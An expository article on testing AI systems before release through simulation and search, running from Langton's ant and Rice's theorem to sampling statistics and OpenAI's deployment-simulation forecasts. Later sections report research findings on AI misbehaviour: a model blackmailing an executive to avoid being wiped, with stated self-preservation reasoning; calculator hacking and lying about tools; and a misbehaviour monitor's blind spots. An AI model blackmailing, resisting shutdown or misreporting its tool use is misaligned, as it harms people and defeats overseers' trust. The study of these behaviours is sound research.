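# Testing AI systems before release by search and simulation

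## Why some systems have to be run to be understood

Testing by search and simulation is a way to find out before release how an AI system will behave. Evaluators put the system into situations that resemble its future use, let it act, and record what happens. They test chatbots this way, as well as agents, which are language models that take actions such as sending messages or paying out money. Engineers use related methods on self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, robots and game-playing programs.

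There are two ways to learn what a system will do. One is to apply a rule, such as a formula, a checklist, a proof, or a score computed from the system as it stands. The other is to run the system and watch. Applying a rule usually takes less work, and a good rule covers every case at once. An engineer can calculate that a stone falls about 44 metres in three seconds without dropping one, by multiplying half the acceleration of gravity by the square of the time. Nobody has such a formula for what a customer-service agent will do by the twentieth message from an angry customer, even though its developers can read every line of its code and every instruction they gave it. This gap between knowing a system's rules and knowing its behaviour is much older than language models, and it appears even in a system with two rules.

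### Langton's ant

Christopher Langton introduced his "ant" in 1986, in work on artificial life. The ant moves over an infinite grid of white and black cells. It turns right on a white cell and left on a black one, then flips the cell's colour and moves forward one cell (Etse, 2026, *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*).

The ant starts on an all-white grid, facing north. The first cell is white, so the ant turns right, changes the cell to black and steps east. The next three cells are also white, so it turns right and blackens each one, and after four steps it has walked round a small square to its starting cell. That cell is now black, so the ant turns left, changes it back to white and steps west. From then on, its path depends on the marks it has made.

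For roughly the first 500 steps, the pattern keeps returning to a symmetrical shape. Then the symmetry breaks, and the ant wanders without visible order until about step 10,000. After that, with no change in the rules, it begins to repeat a cycle of 104 steps, which researchers call the highway. Each cycle recreates the same pattern two cells away horizontally and two vertically, so the ant travels along a diagonal forever (Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao, 2024, *Ants on the highway*). People know about the highway from running the ant, and nobody has found a way to derive it from the two rules alone.

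Once the highway has begun, the ant's later positions can be calculated without running it further. It moves two cells horizontally and two vertically every 104 steps, so in the 990,000 steps between the end of the disordered phase and step 1,000,000, it travels about 19,000 cells in each direction. But nobody could have known to use this shortcut before someone had run the first 10,000 steps.

Every simulation that began with all but finitely many cells the same colour has ended on the highway. Nobody has proved that this must happen from every such start, and *Sideways on the highways* (2025) reports little progress towards proving or disproving it, despite a lot of theoretical and experimental work.

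Mathematicians have proved a different claim, that the ant never stays inside a finite region, whatever the starting pattern. No number of runs could establish this. Gajardo and colleagues give the argument in a few lines. Every turn is a quarter turn, so horizontal and vertical moves alternate. The ant also alternates between the two colours of an imaginary chessboard laid over the grid, so it always enters a given cell horizontally, or always vertically. Suppose the ant stayed in a finite region for ever. Each step is reversible, so its path would be a closed loop, and it would visit every cell on the loop again and again. The loop must include a corner, a cell with only two neighbours in the loop, at right angles to each other. The ant can enter the corner only from one of these neighbours and leave only towards the other, which always requires the same turn, say to the left. But the corner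 flips colour at each visit, so on the next visit the ant turns right and leaves the loop, which contradicts the assumption.

Etse has since derived a limit on how long the ant can stay inside a connected region of *d* cells. No colouring of the region can occur twice while the ant is inside, so it must leave within 2ᵈ steps. For a three-by-three square, that limit is 512 steps, and a sharper bound for squares reduces it to 24. Whether somebody has to run a system therefore depends on the question as much as on the system. A proof shows that the ant will leave any finite region, but so far people have to simulate it to find out where it ends up.

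### Computational irreducibility and Rice's theorem

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram calls the general idea computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if even someone who knows its rules and exact starting conditions can't predict its behaviour without going through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself does. The falling stone is reducible, because the formula for how far it falls takes no more work for three hundred seconds than for three.

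Wolfram argues that such systems must exist because universal systems exist, that is, systems that can carry out any computation when set up correctly. If a method could always compute a universal system's future state faster than the system reaches it, the system could simulate that method and would then have to run faster than itself, which is impossible. Langton's ant is universal. In *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, Gajardo, Moreira and Goles built logic gates out of patterns of cells, so that the ant's walk through them computes any circuit of AND and NOT operations. They also showed that the ant can simulate any computer, though this requires an infinite (but finitely described) starting pattern.

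Wolfram initially defined a computationally irreducible system as one whose step *n* can be known only by going through all the steps before it. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) notes that this definition is not robust, because it would exclude a system if some method could reach step *n* through slightly altered versions of those steps, even if that method saved no work. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) repairs the definition and proves that if a system meets it, no computation of the *n*th state can be faster than the simulation itself. Whether a particular system meets the definition still has to be proved, and such proofs are rare. Wolfram writes that many of the systems in his book are "no doubt" irreducible, but this is a judgement rather than a proven result.

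It matters more for testing that irreducibility concerns a system's exact state, which evaluators seldom need. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied the 256 simplest cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, discarded some of the information about each block, and checked whether what remained followed a rule of its own. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256. Some of these coarser rules are shortcuts, but others can be as complicated as the original. Rule 146, for example, produces seemingly random patterns but becomes a very simple rule if the observer records only whether all three cells of a block are black.

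Rule 110, the only one of the 256 automata that they knew to be provably irreducible, also has a predictable coarse version, but all it predicts is that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. A physicist would find this almost trivial, but it is more interesting for safety because safety claims often have the same form, that a particular bad pattern never appears.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, in finite time and for every program, whether the program has a given property. This holds for any property that depends on what programs do, rather than how their text is written, and that some programs have and others lack.

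The proof shows that such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing had proved unsolvable in general. If a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever makes a wrong payment, it could also be used to decide whether any program A with no access to money ever stops. We would give the checker a new program that first runs A to its end and then makes a wrong payment. This new program makes a wrong payment exactly when A stops. No procedure can decide whether A stops for every A, so no such checker exists.

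*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI and concludes that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy a given standard. This doesn't rule out guarantees for particular systems, and the paper argues that developers can build systems with guarantees from the ground up instead of trying to certify existing ones. The theorem also doesn't cover facts about a program's written description. For example, it is possible to decide whether a machine has at most 100 states, as noted in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which is otherwise pessimistic about verification.

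For restricted classes of systems, the obstacle is often computing time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results of this sort. For example, verifying even simple properties of neural networks made of ReLU units (which pass positive inputs on and turn negative ones into zero) is NP-complete. Procedures for doing this exist, but every known one can take impractically long in the worst case. The paper adds that such results do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

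Neither computational irreducibility nor Rice's theorem rules out a shortcut, a proof or a bound for the particular system being evaluated. Running a program doesn't get around Rice's theorem. If a run reaches a wrong payment, that shows the program can make one, but a million steps without one don't rule out a wrong payment at the next step.

### Static scores and lookahead in chess

Perfect play in chess is decidable but would take too long to compute. Claude Shannon (1950) observed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that every game must end after a finite number of moves, so a machine could in principle play perfectly by working through every continuation. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves by each player, which gives about 10¹²⁰ continuations. A machine that calculated one per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to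 choose its first move.

Shannon therefore proposed an approximate score, f(P), for a position P. It counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves, and subtracts Black's total from White's. This is a static evaluation, meaning that it scores the current position without playing out any further moves, so it can mislead in the middle of an exchange. When White takes Black's queen, f puts White nine points ahead, even if Black can take White's queen on the next move and erase the lead.

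Shannon's remedy was to keep the formula and apply it later. The machine goes through each of its own moves and each of the opponent's replies, and scores only the positions at the end. It then assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it. For one move on each side, White picks the move with the value

max over White's moves of ( min over Black's replies of f(resulting position) ).

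In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The replies that are worst for White leave it with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that guarantees at least +1. The same procedure, which takes the maximum score on White's turns and the minimum on Black's, extends to any depth.

Lookahead search compares possible continuations several steps deep to find the best or the worst. The number of steps it looks ahead is its horizon, and the computation needed grows quickly with it. In chess, looking three moves ahead for each side already means evaluating about 10⁹ positions, which takes more than 16 minutes for a single move at one microsecond per position. Shannon suggested following only the more forcing lines and stopping only in quiet positions, where no capture is pending.

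He also remarked that the designer of such a program could, in a sense, calculate every move it will make, but in practice would not have time. The developer of a language model is in much the same position.

### A refund agent

Suppose that an online shop wants a language-model agent to handle refunds. The shop writes three rules for it:

- If a parcel is more than five days late, send a replacement free of charge under a new order number.
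- A replacement carries the same return rights as the original purchase.
- When a customer returns an item within 30 days of delivery, refund its price, once per order number.

Each rule is sound. The second, for instance, protects a customer whose replacement turns out to be faulty.

A customer pays $80 for headphones. The parcel is late, so the agent sends a replacement. The customer sends the replacement back, and the agent refunds $80. A week later the first parcel arrives. The customer returns that one too, and the agent refunds another $80. The shop has taken in $80 and paid out $160. A checker that compares each action with the rules will find no fault, because every action was permitted and the loss comes from the order in which the agent took them.

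The agent here is the AI system under test. The evaluator can't wait for real customers and real late parcels, so a simulator stands in for them. It might combine a small program that sets when parcels arrive with a second language model that writes the customer's messages. A rollout is one run of the agent from a starting situation, such as the first complaint about the parcel. The sequence of situations and actions it produces is called a trajectory.

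The horizon of a rollout is the number of steps it runs. This story has six steps: the complaint, the replacement, the first return, the first refund, the second return and the second refund. With a horizon of four, the evaluator scores an outcome in which the customer is satisfied and the shop has paid out exactly what it took in. As in the queens example, that score is correct for the point where the rollout stops, but it comes too early to include the loss, which appears only at step six.

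The evaluator also needs to define a failure event, the outcome that the test looks for or counts, precisely enough for a program to detect it. For example, the evaluator could use "the refunds on one payment add up to more than the payment" but not "the agent is too generous", which is too vague.

The evaluator learns little from one rollout, because the agent's answers and the customers' behaviour vary from run to run. In some runs the customer keeps the second parcel, and in others the agent notices that the two orders belong together and asks a member of staff. A Monte Carlo estimate therefore uses many rollouts with randomly drawn circumstances. If *k* of *n* rollouts contain the failure event, the estimated probability of failure is *k*/*n*. With 30 double refunds in 2,000 rollouts, that is 1.5 per cent.

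This figure describes the simulated shop. If half of the missing parcels turn up late in the simulator but hardly any do in reality, the estimate will be far too high, and running another 20,000 rollouts will not correct it.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a double refund can happen at all can search for one instead, which takes less work. The search assumes that the customer always picks the continuation that is worst for the shop, just as Shannon's program assumes that Black always picks the one that is worst for White, and it may find the six steps quickly. (Monte Carlo tree search is one algorithm that combines this kind of search with random rollouts.) However, the search doesn't measure how often ordinary customers would take that path.

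### When a rule is the better tool

A simulation covers only the cases that somebody ran, so it can miss rare behaviour. Gajardo and colleagues simulated generalised ants, which follow the same kind of rule with more than two colours. For each ant they drew at least 100 million random starting patterns and ran each one for 100,000 steps. The ant with the rule LLRL (turn left on the first, second and fourth colours and right on the third) reached a highway in about 23 per cent of the runs. Nearly all of those highways had a cycle of 384 steps. Four other cycle lengths together made up about three in a million of the highways. Someone who had stopped after ten thousand runs would almost certainly have found only the 384-step cycle.

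The three mathematicians take this as a hint that Langton's original ant might also have other endings, so rare that no simulation has produced them. *Sideways on the highways* adds to the case for caution by showing that a generalised version of the highway conjecture fails for related ants. The original conjecture could still be true, but an unbroken record of simulations is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

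Shannon mentions Nim, a game in which players take matches from several piles. A proven rule shows who can win from any position, without looking ahead. The rule uses the pile sizes written in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position; otherwise, that player can win. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11. Each column has two ones, so the player about to move will lose against correct play.

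He also proves, without playing out any games, that if chess players were allowed to pass, White could get at least a draw however Black played. Nobody knows how ordinary chess ends with perfect play. In the altered game, White plays a winning first move if there is one. If there isn't, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of White's starting position, which also has no winning move.

The refund agent allows something similar. Let the payment software keep a running total of refunds for each payment, count a replacement under the payment for the original, and block any refund that would push the total above what the customer paid. The total starts at zero and no permitted step can take it past the limit, so it never passes the limit, whatever the customer writes and however long the conversation lasts. The evaluator needs no rollouts to know this, and could not have learned it from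 any number of them. (The shop may of course discover that it needs the cap only because a rollout ended in a double refund.)

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. It fails if the agent can also hand out store credit that the software does not count. It also does not cover other failures, such as refusing a refund the agent owes or giving one customer's address to another. A rule is the better choice when someone can state the failure exactly and one simple part of the system controls whether it can happen. Neither condition is met when the question is whether the agent deals sensibly with a distressed customer over twenty messages, so the evaluator has to run the agent to find out.

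## Deciding what to measure and how many runs are needed

The online shop might want to know whether its refund agent can ever refund one purchase twice, how often it will do so with real customers, and whether the new version does so more often than the current one. Each question needs its own test, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A search for the worst case can show only that a double refund is possible. To estimate how often it will happen, the evaluator has to sample situations at random from the shop's actual business, including routine ones.

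The evaluator compares two versions by giving both the same situations and applying the same definition of failure. The situations should resemble the shop's real business, because a version that handles hostile customers better may do worse with ordinary ones.

### Defining the failure event

A definition works if two graders who read the same trajectory separately give it the same label. "The refunds on one payment add up to more than the payment" nearly meets this standard, but graders might disagree about whether to count store credit, a refund that the agent promised but the software never issued, or a refund that a member of staff approved. The evaluator has to settle such cases in writing before the count begins, and decide what evidence the graders may see.

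*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. One of them, "fabricated facts", means presenting information as true when the model's written reasoning indicates that it isn't. To apply that definition, a grader needs to see the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Driving researchers have the same trouble with the word "crash". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares self-driving cars with human drivers. For years, self-driving companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and wrote rules for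 doubtful cases. A crash counted if an airbag deployed, whatever the other damage, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes met the standard.

A definition can also leave out too much. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, counts crashes with a "serious injury or worse". If it counted serious injuries but not deaths, a change that turned serious injuries into deaths would look like an improvement.

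The failure rate also depends on the unit being counted. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed car per 100 miles. Waymo points out that comparing one kind of rate with the other can make an average fleet look twice as dangerous as it is. For a chatbot, the unit might be a reply or a whole conversation. If one reply in 1,000 fails and failures are independent, nearly 5 per cent of 50-reply conversations will contain at least one failure.

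To check a definition, two graders can label the same sample independently. Their overall agreement is a poor guide when failures are rare. If each flags ten of 10,000 trajectories, with none in common, they still agree on 99.8 per cent of the sample. A more useful measure is the number of trajectories that both graders flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged.

### How precise a random sample is

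If a failure has probability *p* and the evaluator runs *n* independent rollouts, the observed share of failures has a standard error of

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

In the earlier example, 30 of 2,000 rollouts ended in a double refund, a rate of 1.5 per cent with a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points. An estimate like this falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95 per cent of the time, so the shop can work with a range of roughly 1 to 2 per cent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

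When failures are rare, the precision of the estimated failure rate depends mostly on how many failures the evaluator sees. With *k* failures, the standard error is roughly 1/√*k* of the estimate, so 30 failures give an error of about 18 per cent and 100 failures give 10 per cent. If failures happen once in 100,000 rollouts, seeing 100 takes about ten million rollouts.

If there are no failures at all, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right. Evaluators use the rule of three instead. The chance that *N* independent rollouts all go well is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence:

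(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

After 2,000 rollouts without a double refund, the upper bound on the double-refund rate is 0.15 per cent. To get a best guess instead, Williams and colleagues use (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of failures in *N* rollouts. This gives about 0.025 per cent here.

A record with no crashes is stronger evidence of safety when it covers more miles. Through June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had had no crash with a serious injury or worse in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction for both. In Los Angeles they had driven 67.1 million miles. At the local human rate of 0.15 such crashes per million miles, people would have had about ten over that distance. The rule of three puts the cars' rate below about 0.045, less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta they had driven only 8.6 million miles, so the upper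 bound is 0.35 per million miles. That is above the human rate there of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone can't show that the cars are safer than people.

### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report from 2016, used this kind of reasoning to work out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive the following distance without a single death:

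*N* = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. One death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that some claims about deaths and injuries would require hundreds of billions of miles. Automotive Fleet quoted Paddock as saying that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release.

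Lorenzo Strigini notes in a mailing-list message, quoted in Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the calculation assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Strictly speaking, every software update breaks this assumption. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them would weaken the statistics, so its record describes the whole programme better than it describes the latest release.

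Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of about 58. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. In its data through March 2026, it explained that its mileage was too low for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

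The IIHS researchers, who are independent of Waymo, examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies hadn't published their mileage.

This evidence is strong, but it comes from cars already in service. Waymo calls its crash data retrospective and uses a separate safety case to decide whether the cars are ready. Kalra and Paddock's point about testing before release still holds.

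### The smallest new problem an audit can detect

So far, the evaluator has known which failure to count, but a new model can also misbehave in ways nobody has listed. Alongside their forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a detection threshold for an audit of real ChatGPT conversations after release. This was the lowest rate at which a new type of misbehaviour would reliably appear often enough for the audit to find it.

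They required at least 10 occurrences of a type in the sample and allowed for at most 10 new types. They accepted a 5 per cent chance that any type at or above the threshold would fall short of 10 occurrences, and divided it equally among the 10 types, which gave 0.5 per cent for each. The sample came to about 700,000 items.

Ten occurrences in 700,000 would be 1.43 per 100,000, but a type with exactly that rate would often fall short by bad luck. When the expected number is 10, the chance of getting nine or fewer is about 46 per cent. When it is 15, the chance is still 7 per cent. It drops to 0.5 per cent only when the expected number reaches about 20, so the threshold is

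20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.86 per 100,000.

If one occurrence had been enough and the researchers had allowed for only one new type, the rule of three would have given a threshold of about 0.43 per 100,000.

This arithmetic accounts only for chance in the sampling. It assumes that the audit will find every new type that occurs at least ten times among 700,000 items, and there is little evidence for that. In a retrospective test, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues describe this as limited evidence because it concerns one relatively common behaviour. If an audit recognised only half of the occurrences and still needed to recognise ten, the threshold would double.

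The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new type of failure. If the assumptions hold, this is good evidence that no new type was as common as one in 35,000 conversations. But in a service with ten million conversations a day, a type just below that threshold would appear nearly 300 times daily. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Some methods can estimate such rates with fewer runs.

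### When the grader makes mistakes

People can't read 700,000 conversations, so a model does most of the grading. When failures are rare, even a very accurate grader can give a misleading count.

Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 conversations. The grader flags 90 per cent of real failures (its sensitivity) and passes 99.9 per cent of everything else (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it flags 9 of the 10 real failures. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 99,990, which is about 100. Only 9 of the roughly 109 flags are real failures, and the raw rate is about eleven times the true rate.

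Evaluators can in principle correct for this by subtracting the expected false flags and allowing for the missed failures, but only if they know the false-flag rate almost exactly. If they assume a rate of 0.10 per cent and the true rate is 0.11, the grader produces ten extra flags and the corrected estimate doubles. Measuring the rate that precisely takes a lot of work. By the rule of three, evaluators would need 300,000 conversations known to be harmless, with no flags among them, to show that the rate is below one in 100,000.

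It is usually easier to have people read the 109 flagged conversations and remove the false flags. This doesn't recover the failure that the grader missed, which is somewhere among the 99,891 unflagged conversations. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of those at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. To measure sensitivity, the evaluator therefore needs to collect known failures, taken from earlier models or written for the purpose, and check how many the grader flags.

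False flags also make it harder to compare versions. Suppose a new version fails twice as often, at 20 per 100,000. The grader now flags about 118 conversations instead of 109, an increase of 8 per cent. The difference between two such counts has a standard error of about 15, so the evaluator can't detect the doubling. After manual review removes the false flags, the counts are 9 and 18, and the difference has a standard error of about 5, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Even with perfect grading, the evaluator needs about 235,000 rollouts of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 780,000 of each for the same chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000.

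The grader might also treat the two versions differently. If the new version writes longer answers and the false-flag rate rises from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, the grader will raise 20 more flags per 100,000 without any change in how often the agent fails. Reviewers should therefore read a mixture of flags from both versions without knowing which version produced each flag.

In real ChatGPT use, Williams and colleagues measured a harassment rate of 56.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 and 63.4 with GPT-5.4. With samples of about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations, the difference has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be chance. Hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0, a difference of more than five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. The change of model may still not have caused the rise, because users may also have been asking for different things. Running both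 models on the same requests would rule out that explanation.

Most of the uncertainty in the harassment comparison comes from the GPT-5.2 sample, which is the smaller of the two. Similarly, in Waymo's example about crashes, adding more human driving data hardly narrows the uncertainty once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles.

### One transcript is a single draw

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it can act differently each time it is run in the same situation. If a model blackmails somebody in one transcript, the reasons stated there may not be what led to the blackmail.

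*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It used resampling, which means keeping a transcript up to a chosen sentence, deleting the rest and having the model continue from there many times. Comparing the outcomes with and without a sentence shows how much that sentence matters.

In their main test, an AI assistant at a fictional company reads in the company's e-mails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four publicly available models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

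A model often returns to an idea after someone deletes it, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea did not reappear, and counted how many attempts this took. They then measured the idea's effect using only continuations in which it never returned.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four resampling attempts. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes very little, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003 (zero means two distributions are identical). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The resampling neither supports nor rules out the explanation that the model blackmailed the executive to save itself, which someone who read only one transcript might well have accepted. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and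 note that the model's internal workings may not match its written reasoning. They tested self-preservation only in this scenario.

They also tried to discourage the blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other transcripts had little effect. Sentences that the model produced when resampled at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. An evaluator who edits a transcript by hand to see what the model would have done may therefore underestimate how easily its decision could have changed.

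A third experiment used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, the researchers took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model longer and longer portions of that chain of thought, and generated 100 continuations from each. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually rather than jumping at any one sentence. A grader that looks for a single false statement in the reasoning could easily miss this influence.

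Resampling 100 times from each sentence of a 60-sentence chain of thought takes 6,000 continuations, all of them about one situation. To study how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues instead generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their average effect.

Evaluators who want to know how often a failure happens face a similar choice between more situations and more repeats. Rollouts from the same starting situation tend to turn out alike, so they add less information than the same number of rollouts from different situations. If there are *m* rollouts from each situation and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then *n* rollouts are worth only about

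*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 rollouts from each of 20 situations and a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 rollouts give about as much information on the overall failure rate as 183 rollouts from 183 different situations.

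## Replaying recorded use with a new model

A company that already runs a chatbot can draw a large supply of realistic test situations from the conversations people had with the previous version. OpenAI uses these conversations to test candidate models, which it has not yet released. Evaluators cut off a recorded conversation after one of the user's messages and have the candidate model write the next reply. The part they keep is called the prefix. Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation.

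The online shop could do the same with last month's customer conversations, cutting each one at a customer's message and letting the new refund agent answer. The shop wouldn't have to guess what customers write or how many are angry, and no customer would see the new agent's answers.

### The five steps

1. The evaluators draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations and keep each one with everything that came before it.
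2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The evaluators add any new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the evaluators run the same graders on real conversations and report how far off the forecasts were.

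Fixing the instructions in step four stops the evaluators from redefining a failure after seeing the real rate. In step five they check whether the list missed anything important, whether each kind of misbehaviour rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also notes that, once the software exists, widening coverage takes more computing time but doesn't require anyone to write new tests.

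The audit in step three is the hardest part to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) provides some evidence from a related monitor, which rates misbehaviour by the company's internal coding agents from 0 to 4. To simulate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed one known kind at a time from the monitor's instructions and had it rate the examples again. Of the examples previously rated 3, 95 per cent still got at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. Staff mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so the monitor could flag a new kind of misbehaviour without anyone reading the transcript. OpenAI is working on extra stages that would escalate unusual low-rated cases.

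### A forecast made before seeing the results

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in turn. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who had allowed their use. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, coding agents, other companies' software that calls the models, and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore describe ordinary chat better than work.

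Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour are disallowed content, such as harassment and sexual content. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output. The researchers adapted these nine from a December 2025 post by Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll on production evaluations.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and, on 20 April, registered the new forecasts used in the main analysis. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

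They compared the forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave, which cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 failed about 21 per cent of the harassment prompts, but that is not how often it harasses people in normal use. To estimate real rates from such scores, the researchers fitted a line to data from the three earlier models on logarithmic scales, separately for each kind.

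A line fitted to only three points can be inaccurate. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, and from this the line gave a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The simulation's forecast was 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

Another, more basic reason to measure ordinary use is that some failures matter little if they are rare in practice. The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-5.6* that this is true of hateful statements that someone can trick a model into making. The argument is reasonable there, but less so for harms where a single success would be a disaster.

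### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over the three releases, there were 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold among the nine kinds covered by the challenging prompts. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts for 7 (54 per cent). Among all 20 kinds, the simulation was right for 84 per cent of changes that large.

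The simulation's lead over the challenging prompts partly depends on extremist content, the rarest of the nine kinds. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts always predicted no change, which counts as a miss. Extremism accounts for three of the 13 changes and three of the prompts' six misses. Without it, the simulation correctly predicts 9 of the remaining 10 changes, and the prompts predict 7.

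Only four of the 13 changes come from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation was right on all four and the prompts were right on two. If smaller changes count too, each method was right on seven of nine for that model.

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5-fold. A forecast can get a high correlation without predicting any change, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others and these differences change little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that nothing will change.

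The researchers had registered a stricter test as their main hypothesis, that the simulation would beat this assumption. If *K* of *N* real replies contained a given failure, a forecast rate *p* received the score

−[ *K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*) ] / *N*.

A lower score is better, because it means the actual count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse.

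A few common kinds of misbehaviour largely decided this result. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, close to the simulation's forecast of 198. Fabricated facts rose from 268 to 322, but the simulation had forecast 127, and this error roughly cancelled out its advantage on lying about tools. The result turned against the simulation mainly because of a large error on calculator hacking, in which a model passes off sums done with its browser tool as a web search.

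The comparison went through three versions. In the table, *p* is the probability of an average result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation were no better than the simpler method.

| Forecasts by Williams and colleagues | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March, before release | better for 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | better for 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
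| Registered 20 April, after release but still blind | better for 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | better for 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| After corrections | better for 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | better for 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

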